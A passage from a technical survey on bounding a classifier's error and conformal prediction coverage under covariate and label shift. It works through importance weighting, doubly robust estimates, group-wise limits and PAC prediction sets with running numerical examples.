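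Passing such checks is only weak evidence that the weights are accurate. Enabe and Provasi trained a neural network to estimate weights on a one-dimensional problem where they knew the true ones, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution. The estimated weights had the right average and reproduced the target's mean and mean square within sampling noise, but their root-mean-square error was still 0.127. For a classifier with a 6% source error, Enabe and Provasi's inequality then allows a bias of up to 3.1 points, as large as the Bernstein margin in the running example. Forcing the network to satisfy the checks during training reduced the weights' root-mean-square error to 0.080.

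A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the weights are right. If a weak domain classifier misses the difference between old and new inputs, every weight is close to 1, the effective sample size is close to n, and the "corrected" error is almost the same as the old one. Enabe and Provasi found that two standard kernel methods, run at their default settings, had effective sample sizes of about 97% of n on each of six real shifts because they had learned almost constant weights. A logistic regression on the same shifts had effective sample sizes between 9% and 28% of n.

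When the source and target domains are nearly separable, almost every old case gets a negligible weight. Cortes and colleagues point out that the weighted estimates of any event and its complement are then both close to zero. An operator could compute a weighted error of 0.1% and a weighted accuracy of 0.1% from the same cases. Normalising the weights makes the two sum to 100% but leaves one case with most of the weight, so the estimate is little more than the classifier's result on that case.

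### Clipping

The usual remedy for very large weights is to clip them at some maximum. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), which introduced weighted prediction sets, had to clip them when it used random forests as domain classifiers. In about 2% of cases, the forest gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which made the weight infinite. Keeping the probability between 0.01 and 0.99 capped the odds at 99.

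Clipping makes the estimate more stable, but it can only lower a weight, so it biases the error estimate downwards and can push the upper bound below the true error. If the operator clips the weights at 3, the estimate in the running example drops to (40 + 90 + 270) / 5,000 = 8.0%, and the Bernstein bound to 9.9%. The classifier now appears to pass, although neither it nor the data has changed.

The clipped weights average 0.8, so the estimate ignores 20% of the target. Without further knowledge, the operator must count that whole share as mistakes, which gives an error bound of 28% before any margin. Clipping does little harm when inputs with true weights above the cap make up a tiny share of the target. Cortes and colleagues expect it to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from estimation error. In their training experiment, capping the weights made no difference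 until the cap affected the largest 1%, and then performance got worse.

Estimated weights may also vary too little even before clipping. On the normal distributions with μ = 2, Enabe and Provasi's network underestimated the largest weights, which gave an effective share of 4.3% against a true value of 1.8%. Clipping raised the apparent share to 6.0%.

### Doubly robust corrections

A second model can absorb some of the error in the weights. Let g(x) be a model, fitted on labelled source cases, that predicts the chance that the classifier gets x wrong. The doubly robust estimate is

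(1/m) Σ_target g(x) + (1/n) Σ_source ŵ(x) · (L − g(x)),

where m is the number of target inputs. The first part applies the error model to the new inputs, and the second uses the weights to correct that model's own mistakes. Its bias is E_S[(ŵ − w)(η − g)], a product of two errors, so it vanishes if either the weights or the error model is right.

If group C again has the wrong weight of 4, and g also gives C an error rate of 15% instead of 18%, the weights alone estimate an error of 9.8% and the error model alone estimates 10.1%. Combining them gives 10.1% + 0.1 × 4 × 3% = 11.3%, which is much closer to the correct 11.6%.

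*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives estimators of this kind for a medical model's sensitivity and AUROC in a target population, and proves that they converge to the right value if at least one of the two models does. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends the idea to cases where past decisions also determined which source labels exist. For example, a lender sees repayments only from the people it accepted.

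These are still estimates. If both models are wrong in the same region, which is likely where source data is thin, the product of their errors may not be small. Both models also assume covariate shift.

### Recent bounds with estimated weights

For a long time, most guarantees assumed the weights were known. *Conformal Risk Control* left estimated weights to future research, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) still requires weights with a known upper limit. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) studies the general problem of estimating the target average of an unknown bounded function from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, including how many samples of each kind are enough and how accurate the estimated weights must be.

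Estimating the weights hardly matters in easy settings. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulated 10,000 trials of a risk limit under covariate shift, using estimated weights. With 10 labelled cases, equivalent to about 7 after weighting, the method declined to certify anything in 93% of trials and never exceeded the limit in the rest. A similar rule that ignored the shift exceeded it in 28% of trials. With larger samples, the weighted method certified in every trial and exceeded the limit in 7.5% to 7.9% of them, somewhat above the intended 5%. A run with the true weights showed that weight estimation did not cause the excess.

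Enabe and Provasi tested a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of a random family of classifiers, on six real shifts. One used records of a Portuguese bank's phone marketing, with the first 18 months as source and months 25 to 33 as target. In the other five, the classifiers predicted income in one US state after training on another. Enabe and Provasi clipped the weights at 5, set δ = 0.05 and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The median bound was 29.8%, far from vacuous, but the median validity rate was 70%, below the 90% target they had fixed in advance. In a simulation with exact weights, the same kind of bound had held more than 99% of the time.

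The validity rate was 100% on three of the state pairs. It was 40%, 30% and 0% on the other three shifts, the ones where the share of positive labels had moved, by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points. In the worst case, the bank, positive labels rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. Enabe and Provasi conclude that label shift had broken the covariate shift assumption.

That is plausible, but the label rates alone don't establish it. Label rates also change under pure covariate shift. In the fever clinic, the share of sick patients rises from 10% to about 22% when more feverish patients arrive, even though a patient with a fever is as likely to be sick as before. Poor weights or the clipping could also have contributed to the failures. Either way, an operator would have had no warning, because the target's label rate is unknown without labels.

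Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, give a guarantee that accounts for error in the weights. They study a classifier that may decline to answer. The operator wants a certificate that the classifier answers at least a given share of target cases and gets at most a given share of those answers wrong. The paper first proves that if the operator knows only that no weight exceeds some limit, then for any sample sizes there is a shift on which every valid procedure refuses to certify at least half the time, even though a certificate would be correct.

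The method avoids this problem by assuming that the weights are constant within cells chosen before anyone looks at the data, much like the three groups. It estimates one weight per cell on separate data, computes how far off those estimates could be, and issues a certificate only if the risk test passes by at least that much. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version with true weights issued 583 certificates and the version with estimated weights issued 8. None of these certificates was wrong. A plug-in rule without a formal guarantee failed to meet its target in 662 settings, according to a statistical test corrected for multiple comparisons. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method issued no certificates.

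The drop from 583 to 8 is the clearest measure I know of in this literature of how much a method loses when it fully accounts for not knowing the weights.

In their analysis, the amount of data that suffices to estimate the weights grows with the number of cells the inputs are divided into and with the square of the largest weight. Going from three cells to 300, with the same largest weight, would multiply that amount by a hundred.

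Using fewer features also makes the weights easier to estimate. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, models trained with weights computed on a compressed representation of the input have a lower expected target error than models trained with weights computed on the full input. Features that differ between old and new data but have no bearing on the label add noise to the weights. But the representation has to keep everything that matters for the label. Breitholtz and Johansson warn that covariate shift can hold for the full input and fail for a learned representation of it, as it can for blood pressure without age.

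## Recomputing the error from group error rates

When the groups are few and recorded, the operator can skip the weights and start from the classifier's old error rate in each group. Subpopulation shift leaves those rates alone and changes only the shares, so

ε_T(f) = Σ_g π_g · e_g,

where e_g is the source error rate of group g and π_g is the group's share of the target. In the running example this gives 0.2 × 4% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.5 × 18% = 11.6%, the same estimate as reweighting. The difference is in the margin. The operator can now put a separate limit on each group's error, and can also work out how high the error would go under mixes that haven't occurred yet.

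### One limit per group

The operator splits δ = 0.01 equally among the three groups, so each group's limit fails with probability at most 0.0033, and the chance that any of them fails is at most 1%. Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial method each give a set of limits. For group C, the exact binomial method finds the highest error rate at which the probability of 90 or fewer mistakes in 500 cases is at least 0.0033.

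| Group | Target share | Old error rate | Hoeffding limit | Exact binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| B | 30% | 6% | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| C | 50% | 18% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Target mix | 100% | 11.6% | 17.3% | 14.9% |

Hoeffding's limits are looser because they allow for the variance of a classifier that errs half the time. The exact bound of 14.9% is also one percentage point below the 15.9% from the empirical Bernstein inequality on the same cases, but still above the operator's limit of 12%.

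Group C accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.3 points between the estimate and the exact bound because it has the largest share of the target and the fewest old cases, which makes its limit the widest. If the error rates stayed the same, labeling 2,000 more old cases from C would lower the bound to about 13.5%, while labeling 2,000 more from A would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. Small groups are a common problem in medicine. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports that performance estimates for patient subpopulations were imprecise because the groups were small and the predicted events were rare.

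### When the new shares are uncertain

The 14.9% bound assumes the new group shares are known exactly, as they would be if a contract fixed them. In the running example, the operator estimated them from a sample of 5,000, so they also have sampling error. Splitting δ four ways, with one part for the shares, raises the bound to about 15.5%. If nobody records the group of a new case, the operator has to estimate the shares using a model that predicts the group, and correct for that model's mistakes. Label-shift estimation, described below, makes this correction for classes.

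If the shares are completely unknown, the only safe figure is the worst group's error, which is 18% without a confidence term and 23.1% with one. It holds for every mix of A, B and C, including a target made up entirely of C.

The operator may be willing to make an intermediate assumption, that no group becomes more than k times as common as before. The highest possible error then comes from giving the group with the highest error rate the largest share the cap allows, then the group with the next highest, until the shares add up to 100%. With k = 5, C and B each make up 50%, and the error is 12.0%, or 15.5% with the exact limits. With k = 2, C makes up 20%, B 60% and A 20%, and the error is 8.0%, or 10.3% with the exact limits.

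Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study this quantity in general. They take the highest average error over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the source, which is the same as a cap of k = 1/α. This equals the average error over the share α of the source where error is highest, which finance calls the conditional value at risk. They also look for the smallest α at which the worst case is still acceptable. In the running example, with the exact limits, the error stays below 12% as long as no group becomes more than about 2.7 times as common, but C has become five times as common. The operator could have computed the 2.7 threshold before the shift, without any target data.

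The method also works with attributes such as age or location that don't divide into a few groups. Li and colleagues fit a model of the classifier's loss given the attributes on one part of the labelled data, average the highest fraction α of its predicted losses on another part, and correct for the model's errors. Their error guarantee loosens in proportion to 1/α, so claims about very small subpopulations are the least certain. They tested the method on models for dosing the blood thinner warfarin in 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average.

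### Classes as groups

Under label shift the groups are the classes, and the target cases don't come with their group attached. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover the class shares from the classifier's own predictions. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, as long as its predictions differ enough between classes. The steps are:

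1. On labelled source cases, tabulate the share of cases with each pair of predicted and true class. This is the confusion matrix C.
2. On the target, count how often the classifier predicts each class. Call these frequencies μ.
3. Solve C · w = μ. Each w_y is the number of times more common class y has become.
4. Multiply each class's old share of mistakes by its w_y and add up the results.

In the fever clinic, 8% of the old patients were sick with a fever, 9% healthy with a fever, 2% sick without one and 81% healthy without one. The new patients have a fever 45% of the time, so

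0.08 · w_sick + 0.09 · w_healthy = 0.45

0.02 · w_sick + 0.81 · w_healthy = 0.55.

The solution is w_sick = 5 and w_healthy = 0.556. Half the new patients are sick, and the error is 5 × 2% + 0.556 × 9% = 15%, as before.

This estimate has a wide margin of error. The clinic measured its recall on only 100 sick patients. Suppose it also has 1,000 new patients and splits δ = 0.01 between three exact limits: the recall is at least 67%, the classifier flags at most 13% of healthy patients, and at most 49% of new patients have a fever. In the worst case these limits allow, the error is about 26%, well above the clinic's limit of 20%. As with group C, most of the uncertainty comes from having few old cases in one class.

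The calculation becomes unstable when the classifier's predictions are similar for two classes. Suppose it flags 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A one-point error in the share of flagged patients then moves the estimated share of sick patients by 10 points and the estimated error by 5. Lipton and colleagues measure this instability with the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the classifier can't distinguish some classes. Even for a perfect classifier, this value only equals the rarest class's share. Their bound on the error in the weights grows with the inverse of this value. With the constants in their proof, the bound applies to the clinic's matrix only when there are at least about 160,000 labelled patients.

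For near-singular matrices, they suggest using predicted probabilities instead of hard labels, or merging the classes that the classifier confuses. When the matrix is too close to singular, their procedure for retraining a classifier falls back on weights of 1. That is sensible for retraining, but in an error calculation it returns the old error, so an operator should instead report that there is no bound.

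Newer estimators mainly improve stability. Zhang and colleagues describe one that regularises the confusion-matrix solution. Another dates from 2002 but works best with recent calibration methods. It alternates between updating each case's class probabilities and updating the class shares until both stop changing. It consistently beat the confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons, but it needs accurate predicted probabilities for every class. Zhang and colleagues propose a method with a weaker requirement. It takes initial shares from the most confident predictions, then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, updating the shares after each one. It was consistently more accurate than the alternating method on two image datasets with simulated label shift.

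### Overlapping slices

Three groups are easy to tabulate, but people often describe a shift by many overlapping features, such as whether the image is blurry, the comment mentions women, or the sentence contains "not". Twenty yes/no features make about a million combinations, too many to estimate an error rate for each. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel et al., 2021) lets users write such features as short functions called slices. It then fits a weight for each case that depends only on the case's slices, using one parameter per slice and one for each pair of slices the user marks as related. With groups A, B and C as the slices and exact weights, the estimated error would again be 11.6%.

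The slices also help when the inputs barely overlap, because the weights ignore irrelevant differences such as a new scanner's date stamp.

In one test, Chen and colleagues raised the share of blurry photos from 1% to 30% for a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The classifier was right on 97.5% of sharp photos and 91% of blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by 0.16 percentage points on average, compared with 0.53 for weights from a domain classifier and about 1.7 for no correction. On a test with toxic comments, the domain classifier did better, with an error of 0.03 points compared with Mandoline's 0.12.

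They then tried a harder shift between SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The relevant slices were unknown, so they sliced the data by the model's predictions and uncertainty. Across eight models, the estimate was off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at most, compared with 6.2 and 15.6 without correction.

The theorem bounds the gap between the estimated and true accuracy by three terms. The first two cover sampling error and mistakes in how the user describes the slices' reliability. The third measures how much the relevant properties that no slice captures have changed within the slices. The operator can't compute this third term without knowing what those properties are, so the theorem doesn't provide a number to compare with 12%.

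### A model of the mistakes

The operator can also learn the error rates once and reuse them for many possible targets. To do this, the operator averages the error model g(x) from the doubly robust estimate over whatever target inputs arrive, without the weighted correction. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works as well as reweighting for each target. The result applies to the average of any outcome, such as death within 15 years, so it also covers a classifier's error rate.

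The condition, in the version they use, is that g has almost no average error under any weighting c from a chosen collection:

|E_S[c(x) · (L − g(x))]| ≤ α,

where L marks a mistake as before and α is now a small tolerance. They call this multicalibration. A training procedure reaches it by repeatedly finding a weighting that violates the condition and correcting g there.

Under covariate shift and overlap, the difference between the true target error and the average of g is E_S[w · (L − g)], where w is the true importance weight. For any c in the collection, this splits into

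E_S[c · (L − g)] + E_S[(w − c) · (L − g)].

The first part is at most α. The second is at most the average distance between w and c, so it is small if some weighting in the collection is close to the true one. If the collection contains every weighting that depends only on the group, a table of group error rates satisfies the condition, and the sum over groups is a special case of this method. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a related result and adds that multicalibration partly carries over to the target.

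Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys. Within 15 years, 27.7% of people in the source and 17.6% in the target had died, so using the source average would be wrong by 10.1 points. Reweighting was off by 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest by 1.1, and the same forest after multicalibration by 0.5. In a second experiment, on voting, they artificially exaggerated the shift. A model multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable error when a logistic formula had generated it. The operator can check α on held-out source cases, but cannot check that the collection contains something close to the true weights.

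### When the error changes inside a group

All of these calculations apply old error rates to new cases. In the running example, if the error rates for A and B don't change, the classifier stays within the 12% limit only if C's new error rate is at most 18.8%. If C's rate is about 25%, the classifier's overall error exceeds even the 14.9% bound.

An unrecorded group is enough to cause this. Suppose 80% of C are ordinary customers, with an error of 10%, and 20% are customers with foreign documents, with an error of 50%. C's overall error is then the old 18%. If half of the new C customers have foreign documents, C's error rises to 30% and the target error to 17.6%, even though the classifier's error on each kind of customer hasn't changed. Adding more attributes helps only if someone recorded the right ones. Li and colleagues' worst-case method also protects only against changes in the attributes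 the user supplies.

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built image tests that make this happen deliberately. They merged similar ImageNet categories into broader classes, then gave the source and the target different members of each class. The class "dog" might contain poodles and terriers in the source and Dalmatians in the target. *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) describes the 30-class task, in which the class "fruit" contains strawberry, pineapple, jackfruit and Granny Smith apple in the source, and buckeye, corn, ear and acorn in the target.

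Class frequencies hardly change, so a calculation that uses classes as groups would predict almost the same error as before the shift. But the models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Human accuracy dropped only slightly, though people did an easier version of the task with two classes at a time. Training methods meant to make models more robust improved the ratio of target to source accuracy by no more than a few points.

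BREEDS is an extreme case because its source and target data share no subgroups. Recording the breeds would have shown an operator that the new ones had no old error rate, whereas an operator who recorded only "dog" would have computed a bound that was too low. The exponential tilting work mixed labelled target images into the source to give its reweighting method some overlap.

Evidence from natural data is less clear-cut. Li and colleagues used the task of identifying land use in satellite images from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts. One standard model was right on 61% of images taken up to 2013, but on 53% of those from 2016 to 2018 and 33% of the later images from Africa. Some of that drop could come from a new mix of regions and classes rather than from changes within them.

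Mandoline gives a clearer case with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first in half of these pairs, but in only 1.7% of the SNLI pairs that share words in this way. So the slice "shares words" contains very different pairs in the two datasets. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source, but with that slice alone their estimate was still wrong by 16.9 points. Adding slices for apparent contradictions, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the estimate's error to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a domain classifier reduced it to 0.6. The labels on HANS were needed to tell which set of slices was good enough.

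The label-shift assumption fails in the same way when the inputs within a class change. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. They built 560 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets, with changes both in class shares and within classes, and applied the class-share estimators anyway. Correcting the classifier with the estimated shares usually improved accuracy when the shares had moved a lot. But the quality of the estimates depended on how the inputs within each class had changed, and the paper leaves the mathematics of that dependence to future work. An operator therefore can't yet calculate an error margin for cases where label shift holds only approximately.

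### Groups and classes that are new

A new group is easier to handle if someone records it, because the operator can see it. If 5% of the target belongs to a group with no old cases, the operator has to count every case in that group as a possible mistake. With the other groups in the same proportions as before, the bound rises from 14.9% to 0.95 × 14.9% + 5% = 19.2%. Labelling a few hundred cases from the new group would remove most of that increase.

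A new class is worse, since the classifier gets every case of it wrong and nothing marks those cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that unlabelled inputs don't determine how common the new class is. If a mixture of old classes and a new one explains the target data, then moving some of the old-class patients into the new class, along with their inputs, gives another explanation that fits equally well. In the clinic, some of the feverish patients may have a disease that the old records never contained, and that disease could account for 1% of patients or nearly all of them. The bound is therefore vacuous without a further assumption.

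One common assumption is that some kinds of input never come from the new class, but it fails for many ordinary distributions, including the normal. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the ratio between any two classes' densities follows a simple formula in chosen features, and get confidence intervals for every class share, including the new one. The formula has to hold for the new class too, even though it has no labelled examples.

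## Building prediction sets that keep their coverage under shift

The bounds so far concern a classifier that gives one label per case. A prediction set instead lists the plausible labels, and its coverage is the probability that the list contains the true label. A method that guarantees coverage on the target also bounds the classifier's own error, because the classifier is right whenever its label is the only one on the list and the list contains the true label.

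### Split conformal prediction

Most of these methods start from split conformal prediction, a fast version of a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Suppose an operator has a spam filter and 5,000 old labelled emails, and wants prediction sets that miss the true label at most 5% of the time. This allowed miss rate is called the miscoverage α.

1. Give each old email a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the filter gave to the true label.
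2. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 4,751st smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new email, compute the score of every possible label and put the labels with a score of at most q in the set.

If q is 0.93, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 7%. An email that the filter gives a 99% probability of being spam gets the set {spam}, and one at 80% gets both labels.

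If old and new emails come from the same distribution, the score of the new email's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 5,001 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 4,751 smallest. This holds even if the filter is inaccurate, since a poor filter just produces larger sets, but it requires the distribution to stay the same. After a harmful shift, true labels tend to get higher scores, and more than 5% of them exceed q.

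### From coverage to an error bound

Suppose for now that some method keeps the miscoverage on the target at 5% or less, and that on 15% of target inputs the set is something other than the classifier's single label. On the other 85%, the classifier errs only when the set misses the true label, which happens on at most 5% of all cases. If the operator counts the whole 15% as mistakes, the target error is at most 20%. In general, with C(x) for the set,

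ε_T(f) ≤ Pr[y ∉ C(x)] + Pr[C(x) ≠ {f(x)}].

The operator can measure the last term without labels by running the classifier on target inputs and counting. If the term is 15% in a sample of 2,500 inputs, allowing for sampling error adds about 1.9 percentage points when half of δ = 0.01 is allocated to the count. The miscoverage term depends on the labels, so bounding it requires an assumption about the shift.

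This bound is usually loose. If the classifier is right on 80% of the inputs with ambiguous sets, the bound counts 12 points of correct answers as mistakes. Sets that always contain only the classifier's label would avoid this, but their miscoverage is the classifier's error. Leaving sampling margins aside, larger sets therefore can't give a lower error bound than calculating the error directly under the same assumption.

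Prediction sets are more useful when someone can act on them. If staff handle the ambiguous 15% of cases, the classifier decides the other 85% and gets at most 5% of all cases wrong, or 5.9% of those it decides. An operator with a 12% error limit could accept that arrangement, even though the bound is 20% when the classifier decides every case.

### Weighting the scores

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas extended the method to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They use the importance weights w, estimated with a domain classifier if necessary, to change how much each old score counts. For a new input x:

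1. Give each old case i the probability w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)).
2. Give the remaining probability, w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)), to an infinite score, which stands for the new case's own unknown score.
3. Let q be the smallest score such that the old cases with scores up to q have a total probability of at least 1 − α. If there is none, q is infinite.
4. Put every label with a score of at most q in the set.

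With true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size. Suppose we shuffle the old cases together with the new one and lose track of which is new. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, a case with a weight of 5, meaning it is five times as common in the target as in the source, is five times as likely to be the new one as a case with a weight of 1. The probabilities in steps 1 and 2 are these chances, so q is high enough to cover the new score with probability at least 1 − α. This argument assumes that only the input frequencies changed. If the probabilities of the labels given the inputs had also changed, the weights would depend on the new case's unseen label.

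Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. The model predicted a number, so the prediction sets were intervals. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, used another quarter to compute the scores, and drew a shifted test set from the rest by favouring certain values of two of the five features. The target coverage was 90%.

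| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weights from logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weights from random forests | Shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting made coverage vary more between trials because it reduced the effective sample size. The random forests also gave some much longer intervals. Weights were easy to estimate in this test because there were only five features and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), correct coverage requires exact or well approximated weights, which are harder to get with many features.

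Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, worked out how much coverage poor weights can cost. They wanted to predict how patients would have done under a treatment they didn't get, which is a covariate shift problem if the recorded features account for who was treated. With estimated weights ŵ, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where

Δ = ½ E_S|ŵ(x) − w(x)|.

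When the weights average 1, Δ is the share of the target that the estimated weights put in the wrong place. The earlier mistake in the running example gave group C a weight of 4 instead of 5. After rescaling, the weights imply a target with 22.2% A, 33.3% B and 44.4% C, when the true shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Group C's share is 5.6 points too low, so Δ is 5.6 points. Sets built for 95% coverage could have coverage as low as 89.4%, and the error bound would rise from 20% to 25.6%.

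The operator can't compute Δ without the true weights. In Enabe and Provasi's one-dimensional test, the root-mean-square weight error was 0.127, so Δ was at most 6.4 points.

### A guarantee for the operator's own sample

The guarantees above are averages over many possible calibration samples, but an operator has only one. With 100 calibration cases and no shift, split conformal sets built for 95% coverage reach that level on average, yet about one operator in 40 would get sets that cover less than 90% of new cases. With 5,000 cases, coverage varies much less, but nearly half of operators would still be slightly below 95%. An average guarantee therefore doesn't give a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

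Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, give a guarantee of that kind. They require that

Pr[miscoverage on the target ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the calibration sample. Statisticians call this a training-conditional guarantee. The method has three steps when the weights are known:

1. Keep each old labelled case with probability w/b, where b is the largest weight, and discard the rest. This is rejection sampling, and the cases it keeps are distributed like target cases.
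2. For a given score threshold, count how many of the kept cases have a true label outside the set, and compute the exact binomial upper limit on the miscoverage.
3. Choose the threshold that gives the smallest sets while keeping this limit at or below ε.

In the running example, b is 5. The operator keeps all 500 cases from C, about 300 of the 1,500 from B and about 200 of the 3,000 from A, which reproduces the target mix of 50%, 30% and 20%. For ε = 5% and δ = 0.01, the sets may miss the true label in up to about 34 of these 1,000 cases.

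The same sample also bounds the classifier's error directly. The kept cases contain about 116 mistakes, which gives an exact binomial limit of 14.2%. This is slightly lower than the 14.9% from separate group limits, even though the method discards 4,000 labelled cases. Both figures are calculated as if the target shares were exact, and the 14.2% also depends a little on which cases the random draw keeps.

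If the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues give each one an interval and take the worst case. Inputs whose prediction set misses the true label get the top of their interval, and the rest get the bottom. With a 10% uncertainty on every weight, the weighted error in the running example rises from 11.6% to 13.8%, and the bound from 14.2% to about 17%. To get the intervals, they sort inputs into ten bins using a domain classifier and put binomial limits on each bin's share of the source and target. The intervals are valid only if the two distributions are smooth enough within each bin, and they set the degree of smoothness by hand.

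Nine tests used ε = 10% and δ = 0.00001. Seven were on DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as sketches and paintings. The source contained all six styles, and the target was usually just one. The other two tests used altered versions of ImageNet photographs. The prediction sets missed between 4.9% and 7.8% of true labels on average, under the 10% limit in every test. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights missed more than 10% on average in five of the nine tests, probably because of errors in the weights.

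### Sets that stay valid by growing

A set with every possible label has 100% coverage on any data. A method can therefore keep its coverage guarantee after any shift by returning larger sets, and some of the sets in Park and colleagues' tests were very large.

The hardest target was infographics, where the classifier's error was 71%. Sets that ignored the shift had 36 labels on average and missed 36% of true labels. Park and colleagues' sets missed only 7.8%, but they averaged 216 of the 345 labels, which an operator could hardly act on. The error bound derived from these sets is not very informative either. An average of 216 requires at least 62% of the sets to have more than one label, so with ε = 10% the bound can't be lower than about 72%.

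The simplest correction did worse. It leaves the old cases unweighted and divides the allowed miscoverage by the largest weight. It returned every label for every image on infographics, on clip art and in both ImageNet tests.

Sets also grow when overlap is poor. With a 95% coverage target, weighted conformal prediction returns every label once the new input's weight exceeds 5/95 of the old cases' total weight, because the infinite score then gets more than 5% of the probability. With 5,000 old cases whose weights average 1, that threshold is about 263. An input that never occurs in the source has infinite weight, so its set also contains every label. Such a set always includes the true label, which is why Lei and Candès can guarantee coverage with true weights even without overlap.

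The operator can at least detect this failure from the unlabelled target data, because the prediction sets grow, but can't detect low coverage caused by a false assumption that way.

### When the classes change in frequency

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits the weighted version of conformal prediction for this case to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), who assumed the weights were known.

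The operator can avoid the need for weights by computing a separate threshold for each class, as Han and colleagues describe. In the fever clinic, the threshold for "sick" would be the 96th smallest score among the 100 old sick patients, and the threshold for "healthy" the 856th smallest among the 900 healthy ones. If the new patients in each class are like the old ones in that class, coverage is at least 95% for the sick and for the healthy, and so for any mix of the two.

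Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, give the stronger guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. They estimate the class weights as Lipton and colleagues do, but put an exact binomial interval on every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted-label frequency, which takes 42 intervals for six classes. They then solve for the weights by Gaussian elimination, at each step using the interval endpoints that give the widest result. This gives an interval for each class weight, which the worst-case method above uses to build the prediction sets. If the classifier confuses two classes so much that the elimination could divide by zero, the procedure returns no weights.

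The team tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays with six findings, where one finding rose from 4.5% to 44.5% of cases. The sets met the guarantee in every experiment, while versions that ignored the uncertainty in the weights did not. But the team made each shift by resampling, so label shift held exactly, and they used between 26,000 and 67,200 labelled cases. For the X-rays they set ε to 30%, so an error bound based on those sets would be at least 30% even if every set had a single label.

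### Bounding the loss of coverage with transport distances

Another group of methods keeps track of the scores themselves and bounds how much coverage can drop when their distribution moves. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, show that the change in coverage at any level is at most

√(2 L W),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new score distributions (the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other) and L is the highest density of the old scores. Because of the square root, a small movement can give a large bound. If L is 2 and the scores move by 0.01 on average, the bound is already 20 points.

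Xu and colleagues split W into a part due to covariate shift, which weighting can remove, and a part due to concept shift. Computing the concept part requires target labels. In their experiments, they avoided needing these labels by assuming that the target was an unknown mixture of several labelled sources. Across six regression datasets, their training method reduced the average coverage gap to 3.2% and produced sets 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method.

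*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) bounds the average coverage gap over all levels from 0 to 100% without target labels. A classifier gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Taking the lowest and highest scores for every target input gives a lowest and a highest possible distribution of true-label scores, and the bound is computed from these two distributions.

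Bounds on the coverage gap that assume nothing about the shift are weak, because unlabeled data can't rule out that the labels are reversed. Suppose a two-class classifier is usually very confident, and the target looks just like the source. For nearly every input, one label has a nonconformity score near 0 and the other a score near 1. The highest possible distribution of the true labels' scores has nearly all of them near 1, which is what happens if the labels are reversed. The bound on the average gap is therefore about 50 points. Coverage averaged over all levels is only 50% to begin with, so the bound allows for losing all of it.

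Correia and Louizos acknowledge that such general bounds may be loose. They also try a narrower range. Its lower end assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct, and its upper end assigns labels at random. In their experiments, the true scores usually fell inside this range, but that isn't guaranteed. They mainly use the bounds to learn weights for the old cases, choosing those that make the bound smallest.

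### Coverage for every class

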